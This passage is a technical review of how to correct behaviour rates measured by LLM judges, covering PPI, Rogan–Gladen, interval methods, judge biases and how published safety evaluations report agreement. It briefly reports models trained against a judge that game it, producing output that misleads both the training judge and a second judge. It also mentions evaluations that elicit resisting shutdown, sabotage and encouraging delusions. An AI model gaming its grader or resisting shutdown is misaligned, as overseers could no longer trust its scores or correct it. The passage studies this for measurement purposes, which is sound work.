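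Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ separately within each stratum, with a different λ in each, and average the results weighted by stratum size. If the strata are the judge's yes and no labels, this again gives the weighted human estimate, because every response in a stratum has the same automatic label, so the bracketed term in the formula is zero and λ has no effect.

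The method can help when the judge gives scores, because these still vary within a stratum. Fisch and colleagues tested it with ten strata based on the judge's scores, and used the judge's confidence to decide how many responses to review in each. That allocation is risky when the judge is overconfident. On 2,727 document summaries, which people had labelled for whether the source supported them, 300 human labels gave an interval about as narrow as 600 would have without the judge. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, such a correction added little when responses were sampled by score.

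### How the methods compare in tests

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large random samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ reaches the smallest variance possible with yes-or-no labels. PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen because, as the table shows, the variance grows as λ moves away from its best value, which is never above 1. PPI's λ is 1 and Rogan–Gladen's is never below 1, so PPI's is never further from the best value.

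They also ran simulations with 2,000 responses, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8. People labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

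For a test on real data, Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. There were between 414 and 494 votes per pair of models, and the methods could use the human votes for only a tenth of them. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

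| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers at least three quarters of all possible rates is useless in practice. The comparison also gives little reason to use PPI++, because human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, with 41 to 49 votes per split and win rates close to 50%. The judges were too weak to help, since their J was between 0.14 and 0.46 and even in the best case their labels explained only about a fifth of the variation in people's votes. The theoretical result that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone applies to large samples, and these splits had as few as 41 votes.

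For their own method, Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the correction has a smaller variance than a simple count from the same number of human labels. It simplifies to R² > 0.5, where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is better in these ranges:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates for which the correction beats human labels alone |
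|---|---|
| 80% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons, when used to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4. The judge in the running example also meets it, with an R² of about 0.60, so its Rogan–Gladen margin is 1.8 points, below the 2.2 points from human labels alone.

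### Three intervals for the same example

Evaluators could attach very different intervals to the results in the running example:

| Interval | Range |
|---|---|
| The judge's count alone | 5.85% to 6.15% |
| Weighted estimate with the normal approximation | 4.1% to 6.8% |
| Weighted estimate with Wilson limits for each stratum | 4.7% to 7.9% |

The first interval estimates how often this judge flags responses, and it doesn't contain the best estimate of the behavioural rate. It is misleading because it looks the most exact but doesn't account for the judge's errors.

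The second uses the 1.35-point margin for equal allocation, which is calculated with the normal approximation. About 93% of the variance comes from the unflagged stratum, where reviewers found the behaviour in only 2 of 200 responses.

Two misses are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. When the true miss rate is 1%, about 13% of samples contain no misses. In those samples, the unflagged stratum adds nothing to the estimated variance, and the interval runs from about 4.1% to 4.9%, which excludes the true rate of 5.44%. Overall, the interval in this example contains the true rate only about 86% of the time, and when it fails, it nearly always understates the rate.

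The Wilson limits, which allow for this, are 68.6% and 80.5% for the flagged stratum and 0.3% and 3.6% for the unflagged one. To get the upper limit of the combined interval, the evaluator multiplies the distance from each stratum's estimate to its upper Wilson limit by the stratum's share. This gives 0.33 percentage points for the flagged stratum and 2.42 for the unflagged one. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.44 points, which is added to the combined estimate to give an upper limit of 7.9%. The same steps with the lower Wilson limits, subtracting instead of adding at the end, give a lower limit of 4.7%.

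Simply adding the distances would make the interval too wide, because the two strata's estimates are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction. Statisticians call the combined version MOVER, short for "method of variance estimates recovery". Its coverage in this example is about 96%.

A simulation can produce a similar interval. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) write the weighted human estimate as a "chain rule estimate", the rate among flagged responses times the share flagged, plus the same product for unflagged responses. They draw 10,000 values for each quantity from its distribution given the counts, calculate the overall rate for each draw, and take the middle 95% of the results. With the Jeffreys prior, the running example's interval is about 4.6% to 7.5%. The method also works if the judge sometimes returns "unknown" or an answer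 the software can't read. Those responses become a third stratum, and people have to review some of them too.

Hofer and colleagues tested their methods on summaries and on answers to questions, with 300 human labels. The chain rule intervals were 5% to 17% narrower than intervals from human labels alone and had coverage of at least 95%. But coverage fell to between 86% and 92% when the researchers used the human labels both to build the strata with a regression tree and to search for the best number of strata. Evaluators should therefore choose the strata before looking at the human labels.

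Both of the wider intervals in the table contain 6%, so the review doesn't show that the judge overstates the rate. An evaluator who reports 5.44% as a correction of 6% should say that this many reviews can't distinguish the two.

### What each method assumes

The methods make different assumptions about what carries over from the reviewed responses to the full set. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The weighted human estimate requires the same precision and miss rate, and PPI requires the same average difference between automatic and human labels. A random sample of the full set satisfies all three requirements, apart from chance differences. Separate random samples of the responses given each label by the judge satisfy only the weighted estimate's requirement, so the other two methods need sampling weights.

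If the human labels come from a different set of responses, the requirements can conflict. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 on a set where half of the responses were positive, using human labels from another set with a different share of positives. If that share was 25%, the methods would give these results on average:

| Method | Average estimate (true rate 50%) |
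|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25% |
| Weighted human estimate | 32% |
| PPI | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% |

This is the best argument for Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues expect such mismatches in practice because human labels are expensive and evaluators collect them once, while new responses keep arriving.

But the simulation gave the judge identical sensitivity and specificity on both sets, as Rogan–Gladen requires. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the judge reacts to things like length, style or type of prompt. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, and correcting each group separately. The formula can't show whether a judge's error rates carry over to another model, which depends on the judge and the models involved.

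In the running example, the weighted human estimate is clearly the better choice. The evaluators drew random samples from the responses they wanted to describe, so this estimate is right on average whatever kinds of error the judge makes. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a wider margin of error, so it is worth using only if nobody can review those responses.

### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes a developer only has to show that a rate is below a limit, for example before releasing a model. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this that works with an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit, and the model passes only if the data make that implausible. At the 5% level, a model exactly at the limit should pass about 5% of the time.

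The test first converts the limit into a raw rate, using the same straight line as Rogan–Gladen. Suppose the limit is 8% and people have labelled 400 random responses, 22 of which show the behaviour, giving an estimated sensitivity of 0.827 and specificity of 0.984. A model whose true rate is 8% would have an expected raw rate of 0.016 + 0.811 × 0.08, or about 8.1%.

Observing a raw rate below 8.1% isn't enough to pass, because the error rates are themselves uncertain. The test therefore subtracts 1.645 standard errors, where the variance is the sum of

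- the variance of the judge's count,
- limit² × the variance of the estimated sensitivity, and
- (1 − limit)² × the variance of the estimated specificity.

The standard error here is 0.88 points, so the raw rate has to be below about 6.6% for a model to pass. A model with 6% of its responses flagged by the judge therefore passes. If the limit were 7%, the raw rate would have to be below about 5.9%, and the same model would fail.

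Most of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the evaluators knew both exactly, the same 6% raw rate would be enough to show that the behavioural rate is below about 5.6%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and found it in all their experiments, which used comments labelled as toxic or hateful and responses labelled as unsafe.

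Tests based on PPI were usually more likely to pass a safe model than Feng and colleagues' test, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method reports the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, which helps in choosing a judge. But evaluators can calculate those two figures and still use a PPI-based test. When the true rate is close to the limit, Feng and colleagues' condition for beating human labels alone becomes the same as Lee and colleagues' (R² above 0.5).

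The paper's theorem is weaker than the claim in its abstract that false passes are controlled in finite samples. The theorem limits the probability of a false pass to 5% plus error terms that shrink with the square root of the number of labels of each kind. With only 22 true cases, these terms may not be small. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be unreliable for rare failures. If the judge catches all of a handful of true cases, the formula sets its sensitivity at 100% with no allowance for error in that estimate.

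If evaluators drew the review sample by the judge's label, they can use the weighted human estimate and combine one-sided Wilson limits. In the running example, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 7.3%. If the evaluators chose the limit before seeing the result, they could claim that the rate is below 8%, but not that it is below 7%.

### When to report the raw rate alone

If no human has reviewed any of the responses, evaluators can publish only the raw rate, described as the share of responses that a named judge flagged. They shouldn't call it the share that refused or deceived. Using another paper's sensitivity and specificity would make the figure look corrected without any evidence that those error rates apply.

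The raw rate is also the better choice when the review can't show that J is clearly above zero. The correction divides by J, which might then be close to zero, so a small change in the counts could move the result by tens of points. It is more useful to publish the four counts and say that the judge doesn't work for this behaviour.

Raw rates can be enough for comparing models. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, the same straight line relates true rates to raw rates for all of them, so the raw rates preserve the models' true order on average. Correcting each rate separately then adds noise.

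Lee and colleagues saw this when they ranked six models by how often people preferred them on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the correction could use 10% of the human votes, the raw rates reproduced the order from the human votes in 86% of random splits, and the corrected rates in only 46%. When it could use 40%, the corrected rates reproduced the order in 75% of splits, and the raw rates in 61%. Gemini 3 Flash's errors evidently differed between models. With it as the judge, the raw rates never reproduced the order, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of splits.

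A developer who runs the same judge on the same prompts every week can watch the raw rate for sudden changes and have people read a new sample when one occurs. Any statement about how often a model shows a behaviour should include the raw rate, the corrected rate, the review counts and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the review.

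## When does a validation stop holding?

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the responses it labels, so they can change even when the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant cases of a behaviour and 60% of subtle ones. If 80% of one model's cases are blatant, the judge's sensitivity on that model is 88%. If only 20% of another model's cases are blatant, its sensitivity on that model is 67%. Specificity likewise depends on how many of a model's harmless responses look harmful.

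If the responses come from a new model, new prompts or another language, people have to label some of the new responses. If only the judge changed (its version, instructions or cut-off), the old reference labels are still valid, so evaluators can run the new judge on the responses that people have already reviewed and recount its errors with the same sampling weights.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

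Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when evaluators measure a judge's errors on one model and use them to correct the results of two. In the real-data test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judge's errors. In the shared design, only Qwen's answers to those questions had true labels, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma 3 a new one.

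In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma 3's, with an interval for Gemma 3 that included zero. Most of the gap came from sensitivity, since Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
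|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

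Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the raw labels put it well behind, and the shared correction widened the gap. Labels from the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, with a difference of −11.5 points before correction and −21.8 after.

The shared correction made the estimate worse because it only rescales the raw difference. When both models are assigned the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, here −12.7/0.382, or about −33. J is positive, so dividing by it can't correct a wrong sign. The division correctly restores the real part of the difference, which J had shrunk, but it also enlarges the part that came from the judge's uneven errors, which J had not shrunk.

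Fiedler also gives a formula for the error in the new model's corrected rate:

error = [rate × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − rate) × (difference in specificity)] / J,

where the differences are the new model's values minus the old one's, and J is the old one's. For rare behaviours, nearly all the weight again falls on specificity.

PPI++ did best overall, though in biology it overstated the difference about threefold. Its only requirement is that the labelled questions be a random sample, and they were, so an unlucky split of the 717 questions probably explains most of the error. However, PPI++ can't use labels from another model. Fiedler shows that it is unbiased with such labels only if its λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

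Fiedler's simulations tested the effects of a low J and of a gap in J between two models separately. The true difference between the models was 5 points, and the judge had equal sensitivity and specificity. In one series, J varied while the gap stayed at 0.05. The shared correction's intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and less often still as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model and the gap grew from 0 to 0.3. At a gap of 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw labels. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage near 95% as J varied and stayed fairly stable as the gap grew.

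Raw labels can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's labels put the two models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, but the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. The estimated difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6 because the labels overestimated both accuracies by about 39 points.

### Superficial features of the responses

Models write differently from one another, and judges react to how a response is written. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with eleven judges from five model families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts, and people chose the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs. The researchers then altered responses in ways that shouldn't affect safety, such as adding an apology at the start or citing a fake source.

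In one test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the correct answer was a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers altered all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate against another model changed. The table gives the range across the eleven judges, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the change made responses look safer or, for order, that the judge preferred the first response.

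| Change | Net preference over the original | Shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Order of the two responses | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording, same content | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

Agreement with people was a poor guide to which judges would resist the influence of an apology. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often (71%), yet it favoured the apologetic copy by a net 66 points. Command R Plus had one of the lowest agreement rates (62%) and hardly reacted to the apology. If most safe responses in a review sample begin with an apology, a judge that mainly detects apologies will look accurate on that sample, but it will mislabel responses from a model that apologises and then complies.

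These judges compared pairs, but yes-or-no judges have the same weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in other styles, and the human labels barely changed. When the responses read like stories, the share of harmful ones that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. For WildGuard, it rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so WildGuard went from one miss to six.

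Such errors can fall unevenly on the models under test. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short fixed texts to otherwise unchanged responses. The most effective text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" labels to "safe". The share was 39% for responses from Vicuna and 26% for Llama 2, but 8% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model tended to include similar text on its own, a judge's error rates measured on GPT-4's responses would be badly wrong for that model.

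New prompts change the mix of subjects as well as the style. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, judges agreed with people on 64% to 70% of pairs about toxicity but only 47% to 59% of pairs about self-harm. Response length mattered little there, but the researchers varied it only by rewording the same content. Labeling a long transcript with one harmful step among many harmless ones is a different task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, concludes that reliability depends on language, so a check in English is weak evidence about responses in Yoruba.

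### Judges that share a family with the model

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference with criteria that a program could verify. Twelve models judged one another's output, and the researchers counted how often each judge passed a criterion that the output had failed. On programming tasks, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as unrelated models' code (interval 16.6 to 24.6), although 97% of its labels were correct overall. For a judge that looks for harmful behaviour, the equivalent would be lower sensitivity on its own responses.

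Difficulty explains only part of this, because the ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups when the researchers sorted tasks by how hard they were to judge. But Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.83 on the same tasks, and on a test of following instructions only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

Some of the judges' apparent favouritism may come from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The paper recommends measuring errors for each pair of model and judge, which is sensible whatever the cause.

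Differences in answer quality can distort measurements of a judge's preference for its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons, with no model judging its own. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family, Qwen and Yi both showed a preference of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

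Other studies that adjust for such differences have found mixed results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), an apparent family preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error. Choosing a judge from another family is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't replace human review.

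### Models trained against the judge

Training a model to score well with a judge shifts its responses toward the kinds the judge grades least accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which had agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of labels. The training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini later lost a quarter of its gain. When training used a judge that had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the benchmark score kept improving.

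During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. An error rate measured before training would not show this increase.

Adding a second automatic judge may not help, because the same output can mislead both. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used one strong model to train smaller judges and then to evaluate the models trained with those judges. Some of these models earned high marks by producing output that misled both the strong model and another judge on a public benchmark.

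Human reviewers sometimes confirm a gain found by model judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The majority of human reviewers preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. New human labels were needed to establish that the improvement was real, though smaller than the judges' labels suggested.

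### Changing the judge

Changing a judge's prompt can change the share of responses it labels positive, even when its accuracy barely changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with more detailed ones. Accuracy was 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the most detailed, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The published error counts imply that overly strict errors roughly tripled, from 76 to 226. The judge overstated the share of positive labels by about 2 percentage points with the basic prompt, but by very little with the most detailed one, because the lenient and strict errors almost cancelled out.

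Prompts affect robustness too. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, the share of labels that their most effective text changed fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

Replacing the judge model can reverse the usual direction of error. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, ChatGPT wrongly flagged more responses than it missed, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging some responses, a disproportionate share of which were bad. Evaluators who drop such responses will understate the rate of bad ones, so validating a new judge requires counting its refusals as well as its errors. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, which is a good reason to record the exact version and regularly rerun the judge on the human-reviewed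 responses.

Changing the cut-off always trades sensitivity against specificity, and the same cut-off may not suit another judge's scores. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe. Many judges gave high probabilities to actions they had labelled safe, so applying a cut-off to those numbers would have flagged the wrong actions.

### Tuning the judge on the review sample

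Rerunning a new prompt on responses with old reference labels is a valid check only if nobody used those labels to write or choose the prompt. Picking the best of several prompts on the same responses overstates how well that prompt performs, and so does testing versions of a judge until one passes.

Reading the errors and writing instructions to fix them undermines a validation more. In the invented example, reviewers found two missed cases among 200 unflagged responses. A developer could study both and add a line to the prompt for each. If the judge now flags them and its other labels stay the same, its estimated sensitivity rises from 83% to 100%. But those two responses represented 940 missed cases, and the new lines may catch few of the other 938, which nobody has read.

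*CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates interactive learning pages, used agreement with human ratings both to verify its automatic scorer and to choose among candidate prompts. It tested revisions on a separate set of pages, but checked the spread of scores there rather than agreement with human ratings. The agreement it reports on 128 rated pages overestimates how well the scorer would match human ratings on new pages, to the extent that the same ratings guided the choice of prompt.

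When evaluators use a review sample to tune the judge, they should set aside part of it before anyone studies the errors, tune the judge on the rest, and test the final version once on the held-out part. They should divide the sample by prompt, because otherwise a held-out response may closely resemble one used for tuning. If the judge fails and the developer revises it again, the held-out labels have become tuning data and the next test needs new ones.

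### Reviewing each model or pooling

Repeating the invented example's 400 reviews for each of ten models would take 4,000 reviews, so many evaluators draw one sample across all models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), for example, checked its judge on 150 responses from eleven models, which three people rated without knowing the model or the judge's score. The judge agreed with the other raters' average about as well as a person did. The paper concludes that the judge can track relative changes during training but not absolute levels. That conclusion holds only if the judge's errors stay similar from model to model, and about 14 responses per model are too few to establish that.

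Pooling reviewed responses across models reduces random error but can introduce bias. Suppose reviewers have 200 responses without the behaviour from each of ten models, and specificity is about 98%. The standard error is 1 point for an estimate from one model's responses and 0.3 points for the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate is more accurate for a given model only if that model's specificity is within about 1 point of the average. A comparison of two models with 200 responses each has a margin of error of 2.7 points, which is too wide to tell whether pooling was justified.

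Fiedler points out that this uses up part of the saving from sharing error rates, because evaluators need labels from every model to find out whether sharing is safe. The saving comes later, if the judge proves stable on those models and the evaluators use it on them again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers a compromise in which the judge's error rates can differ between groups of responses. Models that write alike could share a group, although evaluators still have to choose the groups.

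### A small check for each model

For a rare behaviour, it is best to start with flagged responses, because checking them gives a precise estimate of the judge's specificity with little reviewing. Suppose that, in the invented example, the same judge also flags 6,000 of 100,000 responses from a second model. Reviewers confirm 60 of the 100 flagged responses they read, compared with 150 of 200 for the first model. They also read 100 unflagged responses and find one that the judge missed.

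| | First model | Second model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 98.4% | 97.5% | 0.9 points (0.2 to 1.6) |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 79% | 3 points (about −27 to +43) |
| Corrected rate | 5.44% | 4.54% | |

(The intervals combine Wilson limits, as in the corrected rate, and are rough for sensitivity.)

The interval for the difference in specificity excludes zero, so the evaluators shouldn't use the first model's error rates to correct the second model's rate. Doing so would give both models a corrected rate of 5.44%, because their raw rates are the same.

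The sensitivity interval contains zero, so the judge may be equally sensitive for both models, but it may also catch 43 points fewer of the second model's cases. In Fiedler's mathematics results, the interval for the difference in J also contains zero (−0.253 to 0.016), yet the shared correction produced a gap of 8.9 points between two models that were practically equal.

Checking only J can also hide a problem. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 15.9 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (interval 7.3 to 24.5). Its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher, which partly offset this in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

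A better test is to choose the largest harmless difference beforehand, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction. With a J of 0.81, a difference of half a percentage point in specificity moves a rare behaviour's corrected rate by about 0.6 points. An evaluator who can accept that error needs the interval for the difference in specificity to lie between −0.5 and +0.5 points. If it extends beyond those limits, the evaluator can review more responses or estimate each model's rate from human reviews of that model's responses.

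## What do published evaluations report, and what does official guidance ask for?

Few published evaluations include the counts a reader needs to correct a rate for the judge's errors. Four evaluations published between October 2025 and September 2026 show what evaluators usually report instead.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into an evaluation. A language model invents scenarios and plays the user and any software tools to try to draw out the behaviour. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The tool's main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The researchers published this rate for 16 models and four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown.

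In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside, such as disappointing the user. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or more was a pass. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off records of AI agents' work just before a risky decision and asked 20 models for the next step. A panel of judges labelled each proposed action safe or unsafe.

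Only OpenAI, in its post on sensitive conversations, estimated rates in real use.

| | What people checked | Who labelled it | Agreement between judge and people | Uncertainty given with the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 40 transcripts | The researchers | Rank correlation of 0.86 | Standard deviation over three runs |
| Pressure Reveals Character | 50 transcripts | Five paid participants each | Correlation of 0.84; same category for 70% | None for pass rates |
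| AURA-Eval (safety label) | 84 actions | Three annotators each | 78.6% | Intervals for the gap between two conditions |
| OpenAI (rates in real use) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### How the samples affect the agreement

None of the three benchmark studies drew a simple random sample. Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts across the range of scores. Petrova and Burden chose 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 transcripts that the judge had scored 3 or 4. Shang and colleagues included actions on which a panel of five judges agreed unanimously, reached a majority or split.

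These choices give reviewers more of the difficult cases, but the main figures in all three studies are unweighted. The MUSE study also reported weighted agreement.

In AURA-Eval, people agreed with the panel's label on 66 of 84 actions, the published 78.6%. When all five judges gave the same label, people agreed with it 97.4% of the time, which implies 37 of 38 or 38 of 39 actions. On the other 45 or 46, they agreed only about 63% of the time. Weighting these two rates by how often the panel was unanimous across the whole benchmark could give a much higher figure than the published one. Weighted agreement would be about 90% if the panel were unanimous on 80% of all actions, and about 80% if it were unanimous on half.

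Agreement on the full benchmark is probably higher than the 70% that Petrova and Burden found, for the same reason. Their human raters disagreed most about borderline transcripts, which made up 60% of the sample. A model in the middle of the ranking produces many more borderline transcripts than one that nearly always scores 5, so the sample's overall agreement is a poor guide to agreement on either model.

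Bloom's sample probably makes its judge look better, because correlations tend to be higher when scores are spread widely than when most are close together. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the tool reports an elicitation rate of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 on both delusions and sabotage. If nearly all of that model's transcripts score 1 or 2, the correlation on them could be far below 0.86 even if the judge is no worse.

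### What the human labels can show

Gupta and colleagues scored their 40 transcripts by hand, independently of the judge. They don't report how well the human labellers agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the judge and how much from inconsistent human scores.

Petrova and Burden collected 250 human ratings of only 50 transcripts, so the sample size for calculating how much the agreement could vary by chance is 50. The raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, and pairs of them gave scores within one point of each other 85.8% of the time.

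They also asked the raters and the judge which of the scenario's criteria each response had met. In a scenario about flattery, for example, a model criticises a business plan and the user then claims to have worked at a startup accelerator. Standing by the criticism is a pass criterion, and dropping it because of the user's credentials is a fail criterion. The judge's F1 score against the raters' majority choices was 0.69 on pass criteria and 0.11 on fail criteria.

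The judge and the raters often gave similar scores for different reasons. Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may be ambiguous or that the labelling interface may have caused problems. Because the fail criteria describe the misbehaviour itself, this disagreement means an evaluator couldn't rely on the judge's counts of them to measure how often models give in to claimed authority.

In AURA-Eval, people agreed with each other on 88.9% of the safety labels for actions, while the panel of judges agreed with people on 78.6%. Part of the gap comes from the sample, which deliberately included actions that had divided the judges but not necessarily people. People agreed with each other on only 63.8% of the labels for how well a model's reasoning had recognised the risk, so Shang and colleagues base their main claims on the action labels and use the reasoning labels only to help explain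 them.

### From a correlation to an error rate

A correlation from 40 transcripts is uncertain. The usual interval for a correlation r from n cases uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96/√(n − 3).

For r = 0.86 and n = 40, this gives 1.293 ± 0.322, which converts back to an interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. A version adjusted for rank correlations gives 0.72 to 0.93. The 0.84 from Petrova and Burden's 50 transcripts has an interval of about 0.73 to 0.91, so the two studies give no reason to prefer one judge to the other.

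Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models on the same 40 transcripts, and the correlation of 0.86 is for the best one, Claude Opus 4.1. The highest of several uncertain results tends to be a slight overestimate. Still, the choice of judge clearly mattered, because the correlation was only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped those models.

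Even an exact correlation of 0.86 wouldn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity at the cut-off of 7, and Gupta and colleagues don't report either. They offer two other reasons to trust the rates. When they grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), the judge agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. They also read the few transcripts that one had scored low and the other high, and found no systematic error.

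This is better evidence than the correlation, because the high group starts exactly at the cut-off. But with 40 transcripts split into three groups, each group is small. If the judge scored 13 transcripts high and people agreed on all 13, the Wilson interval for the judge's precision would still be 77% to 100%.

Their other reason is a test on models with known quirks. The researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to show ten odd behaviours, one at a time, such as treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. They ran three sets of 50 conversations with each altered model and with its unaltered version. Neither the judge nor the model running the conversations could see the instructions. Elicitation rates differed clearly between the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered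 model promoted itself about as often.

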